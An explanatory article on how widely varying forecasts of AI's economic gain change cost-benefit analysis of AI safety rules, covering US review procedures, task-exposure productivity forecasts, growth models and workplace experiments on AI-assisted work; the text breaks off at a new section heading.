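# How uncertain estimates of AI's economic gains affect cost-benefit analysis of AI safety rules

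## How cost-benefit analysis of an AI rule works

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up a policy's expected gains and losses, in money where possible, and comparing them with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing. Governments have used it for decades on rules about air pollution, car safety and medicines, and many require their agencies to use it for rules on any subject, including AI. The official document that sets out the results is called an impact assessment. An AI rule may delay or prevent some of the economic gain that AI would otherwise bring. This loss is unusually hard to estimate because forecasts of the gain differ several-fold, so two careful analysts can reach opposite conclusions about the same rule.

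"Safety rule" here means a legal duty meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Some of these duties fall on developers, who may have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, assess its risks in writing, keep documentation for a regulator to inspect and report serious incidents. Others fall on firms and public bodies that use AI where a mistake can badly hurt someone, as in hiring, lending or medical care. A rule may also restrict or ban particular uses. The term doesn't cover copyright, taxes, subsidies or export controls on chips.

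### The parts of the sum

Every cost and benefit is measured against a baseline, which is what the analyst assumes will happen without the rule. For AI, the baseline is itself a contestable forecast. If the large developers already test their models voluntarily and would keep doing so, a law that requires testing costs them little and prevents little harm. An analyst who expects competition to erode voluntary testing will report a higher cost and a higher benefit for the same law. The baseline also has to describe a single future. An assessment that takes its economic gain from a forecast of transformative AI and its expected harm from last year's incidents mixes two futures, because systems powerful enough to produce that gain would probably also cause larger harms.

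Compliance cost is what firms spend to meet the rule, chiefly on staff time, audits and documentation. It is the easiest item to estimate, because analysts can multiply the number of firms by a guess at the hours each will spend and by a wage. Most other effects are hard to estimate this way. Analysts call an effect monetised when they give it a money value and include it in the totals, and unmonetised when they describe it only in words. In practice, agencies leave many effects unmonetised. The law professor Caroline Cecot and the economist Robert Hahn (2020) examined 167 economically significant US rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 of them, or 22%, put numbers on at least some costs and some benefits. If an agency can price the audits but not the accidents they prevent, its totals will show a net loss even if everyone involved believes the rule is worth having.

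Discounting converts future effects into present values, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. An effect worth X that arrives in t years has a present value of X / (1 + d)^t, where d is the discount rate. At a rate of 2%, preventing $1 billion of harm thirty years from now is worth $552 million today. At 3% it is worth $412 million, and at 7% only $131 million. Compliance costs start at once, so discounting barely reduces them. A high rate therefore makes rules with late safety benefits look worse, though it also shrinks the economic gain from AI if that gain arrives slowly.

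### One identity, and an example

The whole calculation fits on one line:

net benefit = r × H − C − s × G

H is the expected harm from AI without the rule, and r is the share of that harm the rule prevents. C is compliance cost. G is the value of AI's economic gain, and s is the share of that gain lost because of the rule. H, C and G must be present values over the same period, measured from the same baseline.

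In a cost-benefit analysis of an AI rule, "costs" and "benefits" refer to the effects of the rule, not of AI itself. The benefits of AI therefore appear as a cost of regulating, in the term s × G, and the risks of AI appear as a benefit of regulating, in the term r × H. An official who reports "benefits of $10 billion" for an AI rule means $10 billion of harm avoided.

A hypothetical rule requires developers to test their models and report incidents. Over ten years, it would prevent $10 billion of the $40 billion in harm that AI would otherwise cause. Compliance would cost $2 billion, and the rule would also reduce AI's economic gain by 1%. Three forecasters give different estimates of that gain.

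| Economic gain (G) | Harm prevented (r × H) | Compliance cost (C) | Forgone gain (s × G) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | +$4 billion |
| $800 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | 0 |
| $1,600 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $16 billion | −$8 billion |

The rule and what is known about its effect on safety are the same in every row. Only the forecast of G differs, by a factor of four, and that changes the recommendation from "adopt" to "reject".

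The choice of forecast changes the verdict only when the surplus before forgone gains, r × H − C, lies between s times the lowest forecast and s times the highest. In the example that surplus is $8 billion, which is between $4 billion and $16 billion. If the rule gave up 0.1% of the gain instead of 1%, the loss would range from $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion, and the rule would pass under all three forecasts. Disagreement about G matters in proportion to s, so better evidence on how much rules slow AI down (covered in a later section) could settle cases that better forecasts would not.

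Delay also counts as a forgone gain, and the size of the loss depends on the discount rate. If AI's gain arrives as a steady yearly flow, delaying all of it by T years loses 1 − 1 / (1 + d)^T of its present value, where d is the discount rate. A one-year delay to everything loses 2.9% at a discount rate of 3% and 6.5% at 7%. Few proposed rules would go that far. A rule that held back a tenth of AI's uses for six months would lose about 0.15% at the 3% rate and 0.33% at the 7% rate.

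Analysts can make two opposite mistakes with the last term. The first is to leave G out. Payroll data exist for compliance work, but nothing comparable exists for products that nobody launched, so the assessment puts a monetary value on C and adds only a sentence about innovation. In the example, the rule then has a surplus of $8 billion in every row. Omitting the term amounts to claiming that s is zero, which needs evidence. The true value might be zero, or even negative if a rule gives hospitals or banks enough confidence to buy AI sooner than they otherwise would.

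The opposite error is to multiply a forecast in the trillions of dollars by a percentage that nobody has measured. With G at $1,600 billion, a guess of 0.25% for s gives the invented rule a net benefit of $4 billion, and a guess of 3% gives it a net loss of $40 billion. The product looks like an estimate because G came from a published model, but nearly all of its information comes from the guess. Using a headline forecast of gross domestic product (GDP) as G creates a further problem, because GDP counts building a data centre as output, while a cost-benefit analysis should count it as a cost.

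### Who has to do the analysis

In the United States, the general duty to weigh a rule's costs and benefits comes from a presidential order, *Executive Order #12866* of September 1993. It directs federal agencies to assess alternatives, "including the alternative of not regulating", and to adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. Agencies must count effects that are hard to quantify as well as measurable ones. They must also consider "incentives for innovation", which gives them a basis in the text for considering forgone gains. A rule is "significant" if, among other things, it may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or if it raises novel legal or policy issues. A rule on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would almost certainly raise such issues. Agencies assess costs and benefits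 for every significant rule, but as the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* explains, the order requires a more rigorous and detailed analysis for the top tier, which in the 1993 text means rules that meet the $100 million threshold. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small unit of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the results.

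OMB's manual for cost-benefit analysis, Circular A-4, has changed twice in three years. The 2003 version had agencies discount at both 3% and 7%. A revision in November 2023 dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2%, declining gradually to 1.1% for effects in the far future. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB rescinded it in February 2025. Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), had instructed OMB to bring back the 2003 version. At these rates, the switch back cut the present value of avoiding $1 billion of harm thirty years from now by about a quarter (at 3%) to three-quarters (at 7%), with no change in the estimate of the harm itself.

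The same order created a second test. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and it must offset the new costs by eliminating old ones. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* limits the accounting to costs and cost savings, which are discounted at 7% and treated as permanent by default, so prevented harm is not counted. A rule that costs $200 million a year is recorded at a present value of $2.9 billion, and a one-off saving of $200 million offsets only $14 million of that annual cost. An agency could therefore show under the 1993 order that r × H far exceeds C + s × G and still have to offset the cost.

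The 1993 order exempted independent agencies, whose heads the president traditionally could not dismiss at will. One of them is the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims about AI products. Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) ended the exemption by requiring "so-called independent agencies" to send their significant rules to OIRA as well. This extended the duty to analyse on paper, but Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues (2026) judge in *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* that impact analysis is "taking a back seat to legal analysis" in practice. They describe an October 2025 memorandum from OIRA's acting head that encouraged agencies to justify repeals on legal grounds. It also cut the maximum review time from 120 days to 28 for deregulatory actions and to 14 for repeals of rules deemed unlawful on their face.

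Repealing a rule reverses the calculation. The government recovers C and s × G and gives up r × H. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, Farber (2026) argues that agencies now overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back, which is the opposite error to leaving G out of the case for a new rule. Other critics doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits every kind of rule. Greg Leiserson of the Tax Law Center at New York University proposes ending the requirement for cost-benefit analysis of tax and benefit rules, arguing that its formal conventions make no sense there and both slow and distort the work (Hamilton Project, *Reforming regulation*, event page, October 2026).

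Requirements differ in other jurisdictions. California's agencies must prepare a standardised assessment for any regulation whose economic impact in the state exceeds $50 million in a year, and the Department of Finance comments on the assessment. The European Commission assesses proposals that it expects to have significant economic, social or environmental effects, and an internal board checks the quality of those assessments. British departments follow the Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book. Later sections examine the results of applying these procedures to AI.

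None of them binds a legislature. Congress can pass an AI statute with no estimate of r, s or G, and if the statute requires a particular approach, that requirement overrides the 1993 order. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, did not need the assessment that a state agency would have had to do, because the legislature passed it as a bill. In the EU, the European Parliament and the member states can add duties to a proposal after the Commission has assessed it.

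### Could the requirement block a US rule on frontier AI?

In mid-2024, one investigator studied this question using the legal literature and conversations with administrative lawyers. The investigator initially worried that official methods might overstate the cost of slowing innovation and so block any rule on frontier AI, but concluded that cost-benefit analysis would probably not block such a rule and came to doubt that the methods were skewed at all. Many of the individual judgments rested on only a few sources or interviews, and some of the circumstances have since changed.

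Agency staff often write the cost-benefit analysis after they have settled what the rule will be, so it seldom changes the substance. Agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during OIRA review, often for political or other reasons, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1%. It was stricter for a time under George W. Bush, returning 14 rules in 2001 alone. OIRA's economists rarely block a rule the president wants. They have the most influence on narrow technical rules with good data, and a frontier AI rule might well be too broad for its analysis to show how strict it should be.

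The last stage is review by the courts. About 30% of the federal rules that opponents challenge in court fail, but mostly on procedural or other legal grounds. When judges do examine the economics, they usually ask whether the agency's choices were "arbitrary and capricious", and they generally accept a disputed number if the agency gives a reasonable explanation for it. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a data-collection rule meant to help prevent financial crises, although the regulator had put no figure on that benefit. The judges wrote that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, who once ran OIRA, has argued that even a rule costing $600 million could stand on an unquantified reduction in the risk of a financial crisis. Catastrophic AI risk is a fairly close parallel. However, courts would be just as lenient about G, since they review an agency's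 reasoning much more strictly than the number it chose. In the invented example, they would probably uphold the agency's decision whether it picked the $400 billion forecast or picked $1,600 billion and rejected the rule, as long as it explained its choice.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Dobkin and colleagues report that the government now wins about 50% of disputes over such readings, down from about 70%. A frontier AI rule that relied on an old statute could be struck down because a court read the statute differently, even if the rule's cost-benefit analysis was sound.

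The other development is the ten-for-one requirement. Donald Trump's first administration had a milder version, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2021 that it had changed little. Three of the five agencies it studied had not postponed any rules because of the requirement, although the Coast Guard had lowered the priority of 13 projects. The stricter 2025 version required the total cost of new rules that fiscal year, net of repeals, to be "significantly less than zero", and it lets OMB set each agency a cost allowance for later years. To issue a frontier AI rule now, an agency would need offsets from ten existing rules, a waiver from OMB, or a way to qualify for the order's exemption for national security functions.

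## Forecasts built from task exposure

Most published forecasts of AI's economic gain, the G in the identity above, use the same method. An economist estimates which work tasks AI could do or speed up, what share of those tasks firms will use AI for, and how much that will save, then multiplies the numbers together. Estimates for the United States range from about 1% more output after ten years to about 15%. Nearly all of that spread comes from a few inputs, some of which have little evidence behind them.

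### How researchers score tasks

Task exposure is the share of an occupation's or an economy's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 labeled tasks from O\*NET, a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. A task was labeled E1 if a person using a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could finish it in half the time or less at the same quality. It was labeled E2 if the model alone would not save that much time but software built on top of it could. All other tasks were labeled E0.

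Human raters classed 15% of tasks as E1. Including E2 tasks at half weight raises the exposed share to 31%, and including them at full weight raises it to 47%, or 56% by GPT-4's ratings. The share from human ratings therefore roughly triples if the analyst gives full credit to software that developers had mostly not yet written in 2023.

The labels are also less precise than the percentages suggest. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and a task on which a model saves a third of the time falls below it. The annotators knew language models well but did not work in the occupations they rated, and they often labelled an activity without knowing which job it belonged to. Humans and GPT-4 both tended to have trouble labelling tasks that would require several people to change their habits, and tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human judgement. The scores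 are least reliable for this last group, which is especially relevant to an analyst of AI rules.

Eloundou and colleagues mark tasks as exposed to AI but do not forecast whether or when firms will use AI for those tasks. A firm may need to buy or build software, reorganise the work around it and pay someone to check the output, and the savings may not cover these costs.

Some newer measures start from real usage instead. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, draws on what people ask its Claude models to do, so forecasters don't have to guess whether anyone would use AI for a given task. But usage data have a different bias, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with. Their savings on those tasks may be a poor guide to savings on the tasks they do without it.

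### From tasks to the whole economy

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs, labour and capital together. To get from tasks to TFP, forecasters use a result known as Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and $5 of that pays for one task. If AI cuts the cost of the task by 15%, the economy can make the same output with $0.75 less of labour and capital. Put to work elsewhere, those resources raise output by about 0.75%. Adding up over all tasks:

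TFP gain ≈ sum over tasks of (task's share of GDP × proportional cost saving on it)

Firms will also rearrange their work once the task is cheaper. This can be left out of the formula when the saving is small, because firms that were already keeping costs down gain little from small changes to how they work.

The reshuffling matters a great deal when the saving is large. If the cost of the same $5 task falls by 90%, the formula gives a gain of 4.5%. The true gain is 4.7% if the economy needs the task in fixed proportion to everything else, but 12.2% if the economy keeps spending 5% of its money on the task and so buys ten times as much of it. The theorem therefore gives a good estimate for a tool that makes some office work a quarter cheaper, but its estimate can be far off for a technology that makes the work nearly free.

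Forecasts also differ in what they measure. Some estimate TFP and others estimate labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. A rise in TFP makes it worthwhile for firms to invest in more capital, so in the long run labour productivity rises by more, roughly the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60%, a 1% rise in TFP raises output per hour by about 1.7%. Comparing one economist's TFP figure with another's labour productivity figure without this conversion can exaggerate their disagreement.

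### Acemoglu's calculation

The low end of the debate belongs to Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated as a working paper in 2024, multiplies four numbers:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070

The first input is the share of GDP in exposed tasks, which Acemoglu derived from Eloundou and colleagues' data. The second is the share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision (software that interprets images) because good cost data existed for it. They found that at current costs US firms would gain from automating 23% of the vision tasks that AI could do. Nobody had an equivalent figure for language models, so Acemoglu used the vision figure for office work.

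The third factor, a 27% saving in labour costs, is the average from two workplace experiments, one on writing and one on customer service. The last factor is labour's 57% share of a task's cost, which converts the labour saving into a saving on the whole task.

The first two factors together imply that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks within a decade, and the last two imply that it will make those tasks about 15% cheaper. The result is a TFP gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Some accounts give 0.06 because versions of the paper differ slightly. Acemoglu thinks even the 0.7% estimate is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and later gains will have to come from harder ones. With extra investment included, GDP rises by about 1.1%.

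### Changing one factor at a time

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) presents the forecast of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon uses Acemoglu's formula and the same exposure data but finds that 40% of GDP is exposed, where Acemoglu found 20%. The data group tasks into five levels by how much of the task AI could do, and for convenience Eloundou and colleagues also scored the levels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle level covers tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Acemoglu read its score of 0.5 as "50% of the work", which fell just short of his cut-off, so he excluded the level. Arnon included it with a weight of 70%, the midpoint of the range. This difference accounts for half of the GDP that Arnon counts as exposed, and Arnon's reading looks right on the original definitions.

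Arnon keeps the 23% from computer vision, so just under 10% of GDP is affected at first, rising to about 15% over two decades. Labour cost savings start at 25% and grow to 40%. Arnon spreads the gains over time using an adoption curve based on earlier technologies. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and 0.2 points at the peak in 2032, after which the boost fades. TFP and GDP are 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The 25% is less reliable than it looks, because one of the studies that Arnon tabulates under cost savings measured hiring instead. It found that job applicants with AI help on their résumés were 8% more likely to be hired.

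Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, changed three of Acemoglu's four numbers. They set exposure at 60%, from a study that scored human abilities instead of tasks, although a task-based study of rich countries had found 18.5%. They set the profitable share at 50%, assuming that computing costs keep falling by 22% a year. They set the saving at 40% by adding an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster and by using the customer service result after workers had used the tool for a few months. The product, 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Their most cautious inputs give 0.07 points a year and their most generous give 1.24.

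These forecasts can be compared with the gains from past technologies. If AI matches the electricity wave of the 1920s in Europe, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If it matches the computer wave in the United States, it would add 0.8 points. This comparison provides limited support for the forecasts because it includes only technologies that turned out to have very large effects.

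In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) replaced the profitable share in the formula with a forecast of how many firms will use AI in their core business. Their slow scenario follows the spread of electricity, the medium one computers and the internet, and the fast one mobile phones. These scenarios put adoption by 2034 at between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. They also count the saving in task time as a saving on capital as well as labour, since a worker who finishes sooner frees up the desk and the computer too. That removes Acemoglu's factor of 0.57. They estimate that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to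 0.8 in Italy and Japan, which have less finance and software and more manufacturing.

These adoption curves come from electricity, telephones and computers, which governments regulated as they spread. The forecasts therefore describe AI under ordinary regulation, and they are the wrong starting point for an impact assessment that estimates G without any regulation.

The effect of each change on Acemoglu's result is easy to compute.

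| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Exposure 40% (Arnon) | 1.4% |
| Exposure 60% (Aghion and Bunel) | 2.1% |
| Profitable share 50% (Aghion and Bunel) | 1.5% |
| Labour cost saving 40% (Aghion and Bunel) | 1.0% |
| Saving applies to all costs (Filippucci and colleagues) | 1.2% |
| All three of Aghion and Bunel's changes | 6.8% |

Changing any single input at most triples the forecast, but the inputs are multiplied together, so three moderate disagreements in the same direction produce a tenfold gap.

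The units used to report experimental results can change a forecast. In *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief point out that forecasters have averaged time savings with increases in output as if they were equivalent. A worker who needs 40% less time per task completes 67% more tasks an hour. The average gain across the seven studies they review is 37% in the raw figures and 57% after conversion to output per hour. They still assume a 30% gain, partly because the largest gains are in coding studies, whose results may not carry over to other work.

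### Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

The best-known large forecast came from the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2023. Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years and eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%. The 7% is a one-off rise in the level of output, worth roughly $7 trillion a year, not an increase in the annual growth rate.

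A 2024 news report, *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, traces the bank's gap with Acemoglu to two assumptions. Goldman's economists expect AI to automate 25% of all work tasks eventually, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6%. They also expect displaced workers to move into other productive work. Dividing each forecast by its share of tasks shows the effect of the second assumption. Every 1% of tasks affected adds 0.6% to GDP in Goldman's forecast and about 0.24% in Acemoglu's. Multiplied together, the two differences give the fourteenfold gap between Goldman's 15% and Acemoglu's 1.1%. Goldman's higher rate is not absurd, because if machines took over a quarter of all work at no cost and every displaced worker became equally useful elsewhere, output per worker would rise by a third. In Acemoglu's version, AI mostly helps people do the same tasks a bit more cheaply.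 Goldman's global figure is lower than its American one because its economists think AI could automate only 10% to 20% of work in emerging economies.

Goldman's ten-year period starts after widespread adoption, so its estimate is not a ten-year G from today. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that the effect will become measurable in 2027 and reach 0.4 points of US growth by 2034, far below the headline rate.

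*The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), by the consultancy McKinsey, starts instead from 63 business uses of the technology and estimates their combined value at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year worldwide, about 2.5% to 4% of world output at the time. The same report puts generative AI's contribution to labour productivity growth at 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year through 2040. Much of that range depends on the speed of adoption and what workers do with the time they save. McKinsey expects AI to reach a larger share of work than Acemoglu does, but over decades, so its annual growth figure overlaps with the cautious forecasts. Campaigners nearly always quote the trillions, which sound like Goldman's forecast.

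### Newer forecasts and revisions

The usage-based estimates are among the highest. *AI Economics* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds that Anthropic's data imply 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, at least ten times Acemoglu's figure from the same accounting framework. Some of the gap reflects better AI models, and some probably reflects the selection problem described earlier, though the comparison does not show how much.

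Official forecasts have stayed near the bottom of the range. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, assumed in February 2026 that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, as Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports. A Yale team used a survey of economists and technologists to model a faster scenario, in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). The scenario is not a prediction, but it shows what informed people now consider a good outcome. The economist Jonathan Haskel uses investment data instead of tasks and estimates labour productivity growth of up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to the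 announcement of a 2026 lecture, MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Erkan Erdem and Dileep Birur that rapid adoption could raise US GDP by about $2.48 trillion by 2030. That is about 8% of the economy in five years, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption that adoption will be rapid.

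The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief have raised their forecast of AI's contribution to annual TFP growth. *Miracle or Myth* (2024) estimated 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points, and the abstract of a later version, reproduced by the blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か*, gives 0.3 to 0.9. Goldman Sachs has kept its forecast of a 15% gain in labour productivity at full adoption, as Harvey (2025) reports in *Goldman Sachs*. The bank's *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (September 2026) presents AI as a multi-decade shift, which is consistent with a large gain that arrives late.

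| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Quantity | Gain | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues | 2023 | Ten years after widespread adoption | US labour productivity growth | Just under 1.5 points a year | AI automates 25% of tasks |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 2023 | "Eventually" | Global GDP level | 7% | Less automation in emerging economies |
| McKinsey | 2023 | To 2040 | Labour productivity growth | 0.1–0.6 points a year | Slow to fast adoption; workers reuse saved time |
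| Acemoglu | 2024–25 | Ten years | TFP level | 0.7% | AI affects 4.6% of tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Ten years | TFP growth | 0.68 points a year (0.07–1.24) | AI affects 30% of tasks |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 2024 | Ten years | TFP growth | 0.25–0.6 points a year | 30% gain on exposed tasks |
| Later version, via himaginary | 2025 | Ten years | TFP growth | 0.3–0.9 points a year | Same approach, revised inputs |
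| Filippucci and colleagues | 2025 | Ten years | Labour productivity growth, US and UK | 0.4–1.3 points a year | 30–60% of firms adopt |
| Arnon | 2025 | 2035; 2075 | TFP and GDP level | 1.5%; 3.7% | 40% of GDP exposed, 23% of that profitable |
| Anthropic, via *AI Economics* | 2026 | Ten years | Productivity growth | 0.7–1.8 points a year | Savings seen in Claude use carry over |
| Congressional Budget Office, via Third Way | 2026 | Ten years | TFP growth | 0.1 points a year | More investment in AI and more use of it |
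| Haskel, via MS2Discovery | 2026 | Long run | Labour productivity growth, US | Up to 1 point a year | Recent investment trends continue |

These forecasts give a rough G. If US output is $30 trillion a year and the gain builds up evenly over ten years, each 1% of extra GDP in the tenth year is worth about $1.3 trillion over the decade at a 3% discount rate. G is then $1.5 trillion for Acemoglu's 1.1%, $2 trillion for Arnon's 1.5%, and $20 trillion for Goldman's 15%, if that gain arrived within ten years. A rule that lost 1% of the gain would have to prevent $15 billion of harm under Acemoglu's forecast and $200 billion under Goldman's, plus enough to cover its compliance cost. The $200 billion figure is too high for a rule adopted today, given Goldman's own timetable. The disagreement also matters for the federal budget. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings Institution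 working paper, runs four budget scenarios and finds that GDP growth affects projected deficits far more than any other variable.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Acemoglu's estimate covers the productivity gains from AI taking over people's tasks and from AI helping people with the tasks they keep. His paper names two other sources of gains, which the critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also discusses. Machines can get better at work they already do, and AI can create new tasks and products. Leaving out the improvement in machines may be a serious mistake. Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, point out that a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

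A calculation based on today's tasks cannot include a drug or service that nobody sells yet. Arnon says the Penn Wharton estimate omits new products, changes in quality (for better or worse) and any effect on innovation. The exposure scores are also old. Even the OECD's "expanded capabilities" scenarios assume 2023 language models with more software around them.

The largest omission from these forecasts is probably AI's effect on science. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish innovations whose effect on growth fades once everyone has them from two kinds that keep raising growth. One is the general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. The other is the invention that makes inventing easier. Aghion and Bunel treat their 0.68 points as a temporary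 boost. They leave out any permanent gain from faster discovery, which they think is real but cannot estimate. They add that such gains may take time, because an AI system can suggest millions of new materials but someone still has to make and test them.

Some omissions could make the forecasts too high. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large firms will control data and computing power and keep out rivals. Forecasters also disagree about what happens to the sectors AI improves most. Arnon has them grow as a share of the economy, which adds a small lasting boost of just under 0.04 points a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief show that these sectors' share shrinks if people don't want much more of what they sell. Their prices fall, spending shifts to sectors such as care or construction where productivity barely moves, and average productivity growth slows, which economists call the Baumol effect.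 Which forecast is right depends on how readily buyers substitute one sector's output for another's.

Harmful output is the most awkward omission for a cost-benefit analysis, because GDP counts it as a gain. Acemoglu gives the example of AI that manipulates people online. Firms pay for the advertising, other firms pay for protection against attacks, and both payments raise GDP. In an illustrative calculation, he finds that such activities could add about 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.7%. An analyst who used that GDP figure as G would count the GDP lost by preventing manipulation as a cost of the rule that prevents it.

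### Models in which growth accelerates

All the forecasts in the table treat AI as something that makes the economy larger once. Growth economists also study what happens if AI does the research that improves AI and other technology. A standard model has two parts:

speed of improvement = R^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology and R is the amount of research. The exponent λ measures how much extra research adds, allowing for duplicated work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the number of researchers. If AI does it, better technology means more research, and in the simplest case R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of technology is then A^(λ + φ − 1). If λ + φ is 1.2, growth gets about 15% faster every time technology doubles, and the model reaches infinity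 in finite time, whereas if λ + φ is 0.8, growth slows by about 13% at every doubling and the boom fades.

The task-exposure data provide no evidence about those two exponents. The OECD economists cite Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's 2023 review of models of this kind for the possibility of "rapid and accelerating growth" if AI matches people at all cognitive tasks. Under those assumptions, G has no sensible upper limit.

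Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this feedback and still predicts a slow start. In it, machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas, at a pace based on the history of automation in the United States. Growth accelerates for decades, but output is only about 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. The gains are slow because people still do some of the work. If every product needs some step that only a slowly improving human can perform, that step limits output however cheap the other steps become. Anyone who expects AI to take over those last steps within a few years will reject the result, and economic data cannot yet settle that disagreement about AI's capabilities.

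## Workplace experiments and adoption data

Task-based forecasts need current measurements of how much time AI saves on a task and how many people use it. Economists get the time savings from experiments and the usage from surveys, payment records and payrolls. Evidence of both kinds has grown a lot since 2023, but analysts still have to guess a good deal to estimate G from it.

### Experiments on single tasks

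In early 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang assigned 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and short reports, and gave a random half access to ChatGPT. That half finished 40% faster, and independent reviewers rated their work 18% higher in quality, according to *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), which also reports the main results of the next two studies.

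Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as it brought in an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, and the least experienced gained most. The company introduced the tool in stages instead of assigning it at random, so the evidence is a little weaker than a randomised trial would give. The largest saving came from an experiment in which researchers asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave some of them GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a saving of 55.8%.

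Experienced developers working on their own software were slower with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

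That last result should worry the many analysts who rely on self-reported savings. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 42% of respondents to a June 2025 Census Bureau household survey said AI had boosted their productivity. Some were surely right, but the survey can't show how many.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second, so both include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those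 who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation. The missing tasks are mostly those on which developers expected AI to help most, so METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup.

### From a task to a firm

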